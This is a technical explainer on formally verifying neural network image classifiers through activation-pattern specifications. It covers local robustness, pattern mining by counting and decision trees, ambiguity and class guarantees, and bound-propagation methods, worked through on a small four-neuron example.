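# Verifying classifiers through abstractions of their neural activations: ambiguity between classes and what the proofs guarantee

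## Classifiers, activation patterns and the problem they are meant to solve

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Verifying it formally means proving that it behaves in a stated way on every input in a region. The region normally contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be tested one by one. A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and for images nobody knows how to write the obvious one ("every picture of a dog gets the class dog"). One line of research looks for a statement in the network's activations. Inputs of one class tend to switch the same hidden neurons on and off, and a record of this shared pattern defines a region of inputs that a computer can reason about. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten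 digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

The classifiers are built from layers. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, adding a constant to each, and then replaces every negative sum with zero. This replacement is the function max(0, x), called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A neuron is a unit that computes one such value. The final layer skips this replacement and produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. If scores tie, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, takes the class with the lowest number.

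Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their method on a network with two inputs, two classes and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Call the neurons a, b, c and d. All the added constants are zero, and the network computes

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

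where y₁ and y₂ are the scores of classes 1 and 2. Two inputs show it at work.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | c | d | y₁ | y₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

A neuron is on for an input if its value is above zero, and off if it is zero. So the input (1, −1) switches on neurons a and c, while (1, 1) switches on b and d.

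A neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero. Fixing all the states therefore removes the maxima and leaves the scores as linear formulas, which are easy to prove things about. For the states at (1, −1), the formulas are y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂).

The network gives both classes a score of zero at (2, 1), where the first layer outputs a = 1 and b = 3 and both c and d are off. The same tie occurs throughout a wedge of inputs around (2, 1). Proofs about classifiers normally require the correct class to have a strictly higher score, so these inputs count as failures.

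### Local robustness and how little it covers

Anyone who could write down in terms of pixels when a picture shows a dog would, as Bollig remarks, probably not need the network. Most verification research has therefore settled for a weaker property that it can write down. A classifier is locally robust at a reference input if every input within a set distance ε of it gets the same class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses this definition, with the usual measure of distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel. For a reference input x of class i, the verifier has to prove:

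for every x′ with |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε at each pixel k, and for every class j other than i, scoreᵢ(x′) > scoreⱼ(x′).

The set of all such x′ is called a ball, though with this distance it is shaped like a cube. An input inside the ball that gets a different class is an adversarial example. In the annual competition for verifiers, each such question is posed as an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Under the 2025 rules, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

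On the four-neuron network, local robustness holds around (1, −1) for every ε below 1. At ε = 1 the ball includes (0, 0), where the scores tie, so the property fails. The input (5, −5) also gets class 1 and activates exactly the same neurons as (1, −1), but it lies far outside every robust ball around (1, −1).

The same problem is more severe with real images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One test image of the digit 1, unseen in training, is 0.5294 away from its closest training image. An adversarial example, which the network classifies as an 8, is only 0.2 away from that same training image. Any ball around the training image with a radius of 0.2 or more contains the adversarial example, so the property is false there and no verifier can prove it. Any smaller ball stops well short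 of the test image.

A single image could be atypical, but Geng and colleagues also measured the distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was significantly further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 edition of the competition. This is partly because of how distance is measured. Moving a pen stroke sideways by a pixel or two changes some pixel from black to white, a difference close to 1, although people would still read the same digit.

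Measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) suggest that better training could not close the gap by much. The two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. If every training image has a ball of the same radius, the balls of that pair overlap at a radius of 0.37, and an input in the overlap would need two classes at once. Even a perfect network therefore could not reach a common radius of 0.5294, though single images in emptier parts of the space might have larger balls. For CIFAR-10 the separation is 0.212, which puts the limit near 0.11. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust against the attacks researchers usually consider, which have size 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the complaint of Geng and colleagues, because balls of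 that size are adequate for studying small attacks but much too small to reach new images. Current practice often uses even smaller balls. For example, the 2025 competition's CIFAR-10 benchmark for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, set ε at 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

Verifying different balls does not solve the problem. Designers would like robustness in all "relevant" balls, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that nobody has a formal description of which balls those are, so the balls around a test set are used instead. The proofs then cover the neighbourhoods of images that somebody has already labelled. One could instead run a verifier on a ball around each new input, but a successful proof would show only that the network's answer is stable near that input, not that it is correct.

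### Regions drawn by the neurons

An activation pattern marks each chosen neuron as on, off or "either". An input follows the pattern if every neuron marked on or off is in that state for the input. The pattern region is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern. A class pattern is an activation pattern meant to represent one class, and it records the neuron states on which the training inputs of that class largely agree.

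A pattern region has no centre or radius. In the MNIST example, Geng and colleagues report a single pattern that nearly all images of a 1 follow, including the test image and its closest training image, which is still far from it in pixel distance. The adversarial example does not follow the pattern, even though it is closer to the test image in pixel distance than the training image is.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the coverage of balls and activation patterns in an input space that can be drawn. They used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks turn the positions and speeds of two aircraft into one of five pieces of steering advice. For a head-on encounter, the researchers picked three reference points in the region where the right advice is "weak left". Provable balls around these points covered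 4.23% of the region. One pattern learned from the same points covered 10.61%, and a pattern learned from inputs across the whole region covered 26.36%. Only the first two figures are directly comparable, because the last pattern was learned from far more data, although the ability to use that extra data is an advantage of patterns.

### Two meanings of "abstraction"

Papers on this subject use the word "abstraction" for two different operations. One is enclosure, which comes from program analysis. The verifier is given a region of inputs and computes bounds on the values that each neuron can take over it. In the four-neuron network, for example, x₁ − x₂ stays between 1.8 and 2.2 over the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −1), so a does too, and b stays between 0 and 0.2. An abstract domain is the family of simple shapes, such as intervals or boxes, that a method allows for these bounds. The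 bounds may be wider than the true range, but they must include every value that can occur, or the proof built on them is invalid.

The other operation, summary, goes from values to regions. It feeds the training inputs of a class through the network, reduces the value of each neuron to on or off, and defines a region by what the inputs have in common. This definition can be a bad choice, for instance because the region contains inputs of other classes or hardly any real images, but it cannot be false in the way that a faulty enclosure is.

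*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) lists interval bounds as a way to verify networks and on/off or box summaries as a way to monitor them in operation. These uses are not entirely separate. Geng and colleagues note that "on" and "off" are two very wide intervals, above zero and not above zero, so an on/off pattern also roughly bounds the neuron values. A single proof can use a summary to define a region and then compute interval bounds over it.

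### Where the idea comes from

Summaries of this kind were first used to warn of unfamiliar inputs. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) were concerned with automated driving, where a vision system may meet objects unlike anything in its training data. They ran the training images through the trained network and stored, for each class, the on/off states of the neurons in a layer near the output. In operation, their monitor compares each new input's pattern with the stored ones and raises a warning if it finds nothing similar. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, credits them with the technique, and *Outside the Box* (2019) uses a related method to build a monitor for each class from the outputs of chosen layers. Such monitors compare an input with past data, but they do not prove that inputs resembling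 that data will be classified correctly.

Proofs followed in 2019, when Gopinath and colleagues treated an activation pattern as a precondition and "the network predicts class c" as a postcondition, as programmers do in contracts for ordinary software. They learned candidate patterns from data and passed them to Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. One class could have many such patterns, each covering some of its inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents an automated tool based on this method, whose patterns can set numerical thresholds on neuron values as well as specify which neurons are on or off.

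In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (preprint October 2022, conference version 2023), Geng and colleagues proposed a single activation pattern, meant to represent most of a class, as the specification that image classifiers lack. They call this approach "neural representation as specification" and the older one "data as specification".

### The two questions

A pattern taken from training data comes with no guarantee. A verifier can address the two questions that determine whether a set of class patterns deserves any trust.

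The patterns of two classes are ambiguous if one input can follow both. Suppose that on the four-neuron network, the pattern for class 1 marks only a as on, the pattern for class 2 marks only b as on, and both mark the other neurons as "either". The input (1, 0) gives a = 1 and b = 1, so it follows both patterns, and they are ambiguous.

A class guarantee is a proof that the network assigns a given class to every input that follows that class's pattern. The pattern "a is on" has no such guarantee for class 1. At the input (4, 3), the network computes a = 1, b = 7, c = 0 and d = 0.2, so the input follows the pattern but gets class 2.

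Class guarantees for the patterns of two classes rule out ambiguity between them, because the classifier gives each input only one class. But the guarantees can fail even when there is no ambiguity. If the second pattern were "a is off", the two regions would no longer share any inputs, yet (4, 3) would still follow the pattern for class 1 and get class 2.

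## Building an activation pattern for each class

Building a pattern for a class requires a trained network and a set of labelled inputs. Running every input of that class through the network gives a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The pattern is a short summary of this table. Whoever builds it has to decide what information to keep from each activation, which layers to include, and how many inputs may differ from the rest at a neuron before the pattern leaves that neuron unconstrained.

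A summary of a class's activation patterns is useful only if the patterns resemble each other, and some independent evidence suggests that they do. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* groups inputs by the number of neurons whose states differ between them, to speed up proofs of local robustness. It reports that inputs with many features in common tend to have similar activation patterns.

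### What to record about each neuron

The simplest way to record a neuron's activation is as on or off. The threshold is usually zero, although *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also allows others, such as the neuron's average value in training. Zero suits proofs best because the verifier can then determine from a neuron's state which of ReLU's two linear formulas applies. If the threshold is the average, a value below it could come from either formula.

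An on/off pattern is crude because it ignores how large a neuron's value is. In the four-neuron network, a is 2 at the input (1, −1) and 10 at (5, −5), but both count as "on". In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They observed that neuron values fall into different ranges for different classes, and a pattern that ignores those ranges may be too loose to support a proof. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* had already suggested splitting "on" at the value 1, which would give each neuron three states, but left this for future work.

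Another option is to store the smallest and largest value that each neuron took, which gives one interval per neuron and together forms a box. For the class 1 inputs (1, −1) and (1, 0), the box has a between 1 and 2, b between 0 and 1, c between 0.3 and 1, and d at exactly 0. The input (5, −5) falls outside it. Every input inside the box has a and c on and d off. More generally, in any ReLU network, the box lies within the on/off pattern built from the same inputs, provided that the pattern fixes only neurons that were on for all of those inputs or off for all of them. Boxes therefore stay closer to the training data, but they leave out more new inputs.

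Even a box can enclose too much if the values of one class form separate clusters. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* gives an example with two neurons. Four correctly classified inputs produce the value pairs (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). A single box around all four would also contain (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), which come from inputs that the network wrongly assigned to this class. Splitting the four pairs into two clusters gives two small boxes, and the values from the misclassified inputs fall between them. *Outside the Box* also clusters the values, and it chooses the number of clusters automatically by adding more until the fit stops improving by much.

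*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling) also tests other shapes. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while neurons vary on different scales. Octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits on each pair of neurons, fit more closely, but the storage they need grows with the square of the number of neurons. On MNIST, boxes detected unfamiliar inputs better than octagons, with fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The boxes covered four layers and the octagons only one, so the comparison is stronger evidence about speed than about which shape is better.

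A record can also combine neurons' signs with numeric bounds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes a method that keeps only the neurons whose sums before ReLU are always above zero, or always below it, for the class. It then gives each of these neurons an upper or lower bound, chosen to exclude the values seen in wrong predictions. The Prophecy tool of Gopinath and colleagues can also use conditions such as "this neuron is at most 5.02", with the numbers chosen to separate the classes.

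Most proofs in this field concern on/off patterns. An interval is as useful to a verifier as an on/off state only if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because otherwise either of ReLU's formulas could apply.

### Which layers to read

Monitoring methods usually read one layer, or a few, near the output. *Outside the Box* justifies this by assuming that these layers hold high-level information that is similar within a class and different between classes. Storage can also limit which layers are monitored, because the data structure in which Cheng and colleagues keep their patterns handles only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggest monitoring only the neurons to which the class's score is most sensitive. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, this sensitivity is the weight connecting it to the score.

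*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* lists which layer is best among the questions that existing methods leave open. Henzinger and colleagues compared all combinations of the last three hidden layers of an MNIST network. When the network had been trained on most of the digits, the last layer alone was enough to detect unfamiliar ones. When it had been trained on only a few, combining layers worked better than using any single layer.

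Proofs about patterns in late layers can be uninformative, because such a pattern may only restate the network's decision. Take the pattern "c on, d off" on the four-neuron network. Since d is zero, the scores are y₁ = c and y₂ = −c, and class 1 wins because c is positive. This one-line proof doesn't use a, b or the input. But c can only be on if 0.5a is greater than 0.2b, and d can only be on if 0.5a is less than 0.1b, so the two are never on together. The pattern therefore holds for exactly those inputs to which the network gives class 1 without a tie. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that a pattern too close to the output may cover every input with the desired output, which makes it uninteresting.

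In larger networks, a verifier can also try to prove a property of an activation pattern in a late layer by starting at that layer, letting its neurons take any values the pattern allows, and analyzing only the few layers that remain. If this succeeds, the proof is valid whatever the earlier layers do. It shows that certain late features lead to a certain class, but not which images produce those features.

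One of the example rules published with Prophecy comes close to this extreme. It predicts the digit 5 from the last dense layer of an MNIST network, which has ten neurons. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6. If these neurons are the ten digit scores, as their number and position suggest, the rule almost amounts to "5 has the highest score", and the verifier only has to check that neuron 9, whose limit is 2,664, stays below neuron 5. The proof took 15 seconds and covers inputs whose pixel and neuron values fall within the ranges seen among the training images that satisfy the rule.

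A 2019 experiment gives a rough measure of how much of a network's computation a pattern accounts for. Gopinath and colleagues took an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and learned patterns at an intermediate layer. When a new image matched a pattern, they returned that pattern's class and skipped the remaining layers. They had tested these patterns on sample images but had not proved them. Patterns from the first pooling layer, which shrinks the image by summarising small patches, cut running time by 22%, while accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. Patterns from the second pooling layer, which is closer to the output, saved less time and lost less accuracy because they replaced less of the network.

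*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* lets the pattern draw on all hidden neurons, so there is no need to choose a layer. Its smaller MNIST network has four layers of 256 neurons, or 1,024 in total. Using all hidden neurons becomes harder as networks grow. For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, Geng and colleagues built patterns only from the fully connected layers near the output, which have 8,192 neurons in total, and left the earlier convolutional layers for future work.

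### The shape of a pattern region

The choice of layers also determines the region's shape in input space. A pattern is closed if, for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through other neurons. Gopinath and colleagues proved that the region of a closed pattern is always a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points and may extend to infinity.

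The states at the input (1, 0) illustrate the theorem. There a, b and c are on and d is off, and fixing all four gives

x₁ − x₂ > 0, because a is on

x₁ + x₂ > 0, because b is on

0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0, because c is on

−0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 0, because d is off

The first two lines come directly from the definitions of a and b. For the third line, c depends on 0.5a − 0.2b. Since a and b are both on, they equal x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and substituting these gives 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. The fourth line follows in the same way.

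The general proof repeats this step layer by layer. A neuron in the first layer computes a linear function of the input and then applies ReLU, so fixing its state adds one linear inequality. Suppose that, within the region, every neuron up to some layer equals either zero or a linear function of the input. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these, which is also linear, so fixing its state adds another linear inequality. Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The region is convex because it contains exactly the inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities.

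The argument fails if the pattern leaves open a neuron that feeds a fixed one, because the fixed neuron's weighted sum then contains a maximum and the region's boundary can bend. For example, the inputs (−1, −1) and (7, 3) both follow the pattern "c off" with the other three neurons marked "either", since c is zero at each. Their midpoint is (3, 1), where a = 2, b = 4 and c = 0.2, so c is on there and the region is not convex.

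The set of inputs that match a pattern with missing neurons is still a union of convex pieces. Gopinath and colleagues show this by filling in the missing neurons in every possible way. For "c off", the missing neurons are a and b, which gives four closed patterns, so at most four pieces. One is empty, because c is always on when a is on and b is off. For a pattern on the last hidden layer of the network with four layers of 256 neurons, there are 768 missing neurons and 2⁷⁶⁸ ways to fill them in, although most of the resulting pieces may be empty.

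Standard linear programming software handles convex regions efficiently, but the regions defined by closed patterns are often very small, because fixing a single neuron in the fourth layer of a fully connected network means fixing every neuron in the first three. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on a tiny MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. Their largest closed pattern for the digit 0 fixed 18 neurons in the first two layers, and 2,010 training images followed it. A pattern that fixed only six neurons, all in the seventh layer, applied to 5,333. Only one image followed a closed pattern for the digit 9 that fixed all hundred neurons. Sample images drawn from the regions of closed patterns looked alike, while those from patterns on one layer showed the same digit written in different ways.

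A single pattern can cover a region made up of many convex pieces. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, 109,417 of 384,221 inputs followed one fifth-layer pattern for the advice that no turn is needed. From these inputs, the researchers extracted 3,600 closed patterns, each describing one convex piece of the region, and there may be many more pieces.

Patterns that include neurons from all layers are usually non-convex as well. If a pattern leaves even one first-layer neuron unfixed in a fully connected network, it is not closed for any fixed neuron in later layers.

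### Mining a pattern by counting

The algorithm in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* needs one pass through the training data and no verifier. It sets up a counter for every neuron, runs each training input labelled with the class through the network, and adds one to the counter of every neuron that is on. Dividing a counter by the number of inputs gives the share of the class that switches the neuron on. With an agreement threshold δ, the pattern marks the neuron

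on, if the share is at least δ

off, if the share is at most 1 − δ

either, in all other cases.

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. With δ = 0.99 and exactly 6,000 images, a neuron is marked "on" if at least 5,940 of them switch it on, and "off" if at most 60 do. The threshold δ has to be above 0.5, because otherwise the rules could mark the same neuron both on and off.

In the four-neuron network, let the training inputs of class 1 be (1, −1) and (1, 0), and those of class 2 be (1, 1) and (1, 0.9).

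| Neuron | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Class 1 pattern | (1, 1) | (1, 0.9) | Class 2 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | on | on | on | off | on | either |
| b | off | on | either | on | on | on |
| c | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| d | off | off | off | on | on | on |

With only two inputs per class, every share is 0, 0.5 or 1, so any threshold above 0.5 gives the pattern (on, either, on, off) for class 1 and (either, on, off, on) for class 2.

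These patterns cover many more inputs than the four training points. Of the 16 combinations of states, only six occur on this network. The class 1 pattern covers two of these, and the class 2 pattern covers two others. The scores tie in the remaining two, which are "all four off" and "a and b on, c and d off". The wedge around (2, 1) is the region with the second of these tied combinations.

Lowering δ can only add fixed neurons, so the pattern becomes finer and its region stays the same or shrinks. At δ = 1, a single unusual image can turn a neuron from "on" to "either", even if the neuron is on for thousands of others. This matters because some labels are wrong, or at least doubtful. Geng and colleagues show MNIST test images whose official label most people would dispute. They report that no pattern exists for CIFAR-10 at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron keeps the same state across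 all training images of a class, so they used thresholds of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead.

The algorithm groups images by their label, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. *Outside the Box* instead builds its boxes only from correctly classified images, because the monitor then seemed to miss fewer unfamiliar inputs in its experiments. Leaving misclassified images out of a class pattern would also prevent a few of them from making a neuron unconstrained when the rest of the class agrees on it, though a threshold below 1 already partly prevents this.

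### What the agreement threshold measures

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* defines a pattern as "δ-relaxed" for a class if at least a share δ of the class's training inputs follow the whole pattern. Its algorithm checks a weaker condition, that a share δ agrees on each fixed neuron separately. Different inputs may disagree about different neurons, so with δ = 0.99, fewer than 99% of the inputs may follow the whole pattern. A footnote describes the algorithm as approximate and leaves a more precise one for future work.

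A small example from the same paper shows the gap. In a network with six hidden neurons, the ten training points in one class produce three combinations of neuron states.

| Training points | Neuron 1 | Neurons 2 to 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on, off, off, on | off |
| 2 | off | on, off, off, on | off |
| 1 | on | on, off, off, on | on |

Suppose δ is 0.8. Neuron 1 is on for eight of the ten points and neuron 6 is off for nine, so the algorithm fixes both, along with the four neurons on which all ten points agree. Only the seven points in the first row, 70% of the class, match the whole pattern, even though at least 80% of the points match it at each neuron.

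With hundreds of neurons, the share of images that follow the whole pattern could be far smaller than the share that agree on any one neuron. Suppose a pattern fixes 750 neurons, exactly 1% of the images disagree on each, and the disagreements are independent. Then only 0.99⁷⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, of the images would follow the whole pattern. Geng and colleagues report that, on the network with 1,024 neurons at δ = 0.99, the patterns for the digits 0, 1 and 4 fix 751, 745 and 712 neurons, and 79.5%, 75.0% and 77.5% of the training images follow them. These shares are well below 99% but far above 0.05%. Many neurons must have agreement above 99%, and the disagreements are probably concentrated in the same unusual images.

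Raising δ slightly would not guarantee 99% either. In the worst case, each fixed neuron excludes a different set of images. To keep the total below 1% across 750 neurons, each neuron could then exclude at most one image in 75,000. A class has only 6,000 images, so no neuron could exclude any, and only δ = 1 guarantees the result in advance. In practice, it is easier to mine a pattern, count the images that follow it and adjust δ.

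The formal definition has a weakness of its own. A pattern that marks every neuron "either" satisfies it for every class and every δ, since all inputs follow that pattern. The definition therefore does not determine which neurons to fix, so that choice is left to the algorithm. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* describes class patterns directly by the algorithm's rule, in which inputs "vote" on the state of each neuron. On this reading, δ controls how readily the pattern fixes neurons, and the number of inputs that follow the pattern must be measured afterwards.

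### Decision-tree rules

The counting method handles one class at a time and fixes the neuron states that members of the class share, including states they also share with every other class. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) instead used decision trees, which select the neurons that separate one class from another.

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as "is neuron a on?". The learning program chooses questions that split the training data into groups whose classes are less mixed. Each path from the first question to a final group, called a leaf, gives a list of neuron states, which is an activation pattern. The researchers keep a path only if its leaf is pure, meaning that all training inputs that reach it have the same predicted class. They then rank the patterns by how many training inputs follow them and pass them to a verifier.

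They demonstrate the method on the first layer of the four-neuron network, with five inputs.

| Input | a | b | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |

The resulting pattern for class 1 is "a on, b off". The combination "a on, b on" has one input of each class, so the method discards that path, and no pattern covers the input (1, 0). With δ = 1, the counting method would produce the class 1 pattern "a on, b either" from the same data, because a is on for all three class 1 inputs but b is on for only one. This pattern covers (1, 0), but also (4, 3), which belongs to class 2. With δ = 0.6, the counting method would also fix b as off, since b is off for two of the three inputs, and the two methods would then produce the same pattern.

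A tree can have several pure leaves for the same class, so a class may have several patterns. This suits classes whose members come in distinct types, such as 7s written with or without a crossbar, because each type can have its own rule and no neuron has to behave the same way for all of them. But the tree can also split a class into very small groups. On the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network, the tree produced 776 patterns for the advice "weak left". Together they covered 3,742 inputs, about five each, and the largest covered 120. For the advice that no turn is needed, the largest pattern covered more than 109,000 inputs.

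Prophecy's trees can produce rules for "the network is right about this digit" or "the network is wrong", as well as rules for the predicted class. One of its published MNIST rules predicts a correctly recognised 2 by fixing 15 of the 32 neurons in a dense layer. It applies to 917 training images, about 16% of the cases it was meant to capture. The rule for the digit 5 on the ten-neuron layer captures about 81%. The two rules cover different digits and different kinds of condition, but the contrast is consistent with the earlier point about layers. Close to the output, a single rule can cover most of a class because the network has already largely separated the classes.

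A rule that is pure on the training data may still fail on new inputs. About 95% of the separate test images that satisfied the rule for 2 were correctly recognised 2s. The counting method leaves one candidate per class to check, while a tree may produce hundreds, each needing its own proof.

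## How a verifier decides a question about a pattern

A verifier settles a question about a pattern by searching for a counterexample. To prove that every input following a pattern gets class 1, it looks for an input that follows the pattern but scores at least as high for some other class as for class 1. It reports "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds such an input, which disproves the property, and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if it shows that none exists, which proves it. The terms refer to whether any input can satisfy the list of constraints that defines a counterexample.

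A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a mathematical function. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return no answer.

### Turning a pattern into constraints

The list of constraints has a variable for each input and two for each hidden neuron, one for its weighted sum and one for its value after ReLU. For the four-neuron network, write A, B, C and D for the sums that the neurons a, b, c and d compute before ReLU. Then A = x₁ − x₂ and C = 0.5a − 0.2b, and all the other sums and scores are linear in the same way. Only the step from a sum to a neuron's value is non-linear. For neuron a, the pattern's mark determines what that step looks like:

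on: a = A and A ≥ 0

off: a = 0 and A ≤ 0

either: a = max(0, A)

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* uses this encoding with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou extends the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by repeatedly picking a variable that violates one and correcting its value. Marabou also counts it as a violation when a neuron's value differs from the maximum it should equal. When a pattern marks a neuron as on, the researchers replace its maximum constraint with the two linear constraints above, which requires little or no change to the tool.

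If the pattern fixes every neuron, no maxima remain and the question is a linear program. For example, at (1, 0), neurons a, b and c are on and d is off. With these states, the scores are y₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ and y₂ = −0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, so class 2 can score at least as high as class 1 only if 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ is zero or less. But c is on only if the same expression is above zero. These constraints contradict each other, so every input with these states gets class 1. Software can detect such contradictions in polynomial time.

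The encoding can produce false counterexamples. A neuron is on if its sum is above zero, but the encoding also allows a sum of exactly zero, because linear programming software normally does not handle strict inequalities. The enlarged region contains the whole pattern region, so a proof remains valid, but a counterexample may lie outside the pattern. In the example, the software could return (7, 3), where a = 4, b = 10, c = 0 and the scores tie. Since c is off there, the input does not follow the pattern. Running the returned input through the network reveals this. Requiring c to be at least some tiny positive number avoids the problem, but leaves a thin strip of the region unproved.

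Neurons marked "either" make the question hard, because trying every way of fixing them as on or off takes one linear program per combination. The class 1 pattern (on, either, on, off) needs only two, but Geng and colleagues' pattern for the digit 0, with 751 neurons fixed and 273 open, would need more than 10⁸². *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verification problem for ReLU networks in general is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case in polynomial time, and such a method would also solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time. Verifiers instead try to rule out most combinations without examining each one.

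### Enclosing the neuron values in boxes

A verifier can rule out many combinations at once with the least computation by enclosing the neuron values in boxes, computing each layer's bounds from the previous layer's. The table shows the bounds for the four-neuron network over two balls around the input (1, 0).

| Quantity | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
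| x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| a | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| b | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| C = 0.5a − 0.2b | 0.02 to 0.58 | −0.05 to 0.65 |
| D = −0.5a + 0.1b | −0.64 to −0.16 | −0.7 to −0.1 |

At radius 0.2, C is at least 0.02 and D is always negative, so c is on and d is off throughout the ball. Then y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative, so class 1 always has the higher score. This proves local robustness at that radius. At radius 0.25, the lower bound on C is −0.05, which does not rule out c being off and the scores tying, so the proof fails.

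The network is in fact robust at radius 0.25. The bound of −0.05 comes from combining the smallest a, 0.5, with the largest b, 1.5. No input in the region gives both values, because a is 0.5 only at the corner (0.75, 0.25), where b is 1. Boxes allow the combination because they don't record which values occur together. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give a similar example and point out that the bounds on the first layer are still exact. The bounds start to lose precision in the second layer, where the sums combine neurons that depend on the same inputs.

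### Linear bounds

Keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs avoids this loss. Since a and b are on throughout the ball of radius 0.25, C equals 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ there. Its minimum over the ball is 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the proof succeeds. On this network, a verifier can prove robustness around (1, 0) up to a radius of about 0.21 with boxes, and up to 0.3, where a real tie appears, with linear formulas.

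These formulas are exact only because both neurons keep the same state throughout the ball. A neuron is unstable over a region if its sum can fall on either side of zero there. Around (1, −1), for example, b is unstable in every ball, since B is zero at the centre. The usual remedy is the triangle relaxation. If a neuron's sum z lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the relaxation lets the neuron's value h be anything that satisfies

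h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of h against z, these three lines enclose a triangle, and the ReLU function runs along its two lower sides. In the ball of radius 0.9 around (1, −1), B lies between −1.8 and 1.8, so the upper line gives the constraint b ≤ (B + 1.8)/2. When B is 0, the true value of b is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.9.

The next table gives each method's lower bound on C in balls around (1, −1). Neuron d is off throughout these balls, so class 1 wins if C stays above zero.

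| Radius | Boxes | Triangle relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.26 | −0.08 | 0.1 |

The triangle relaxation turns the question into one linear program, but solving it for a large network is slow. DeepPoly, a widely used abstract domain, is faster because it keeps only one of the two lower lines for each unstable neuron. Every neuron then has one linear formula below it and one above it. DeepPoly substitutes these formulas backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, then computes the minimum as in the example above. The resulting enclosure is looser than the triangle. For example, if DeepPoly keeps b ≥ 0 and drops b ≥ B, it allows b to be 0 when B is 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of substitution but adjusts the slope of each lower line to get the best final bound.

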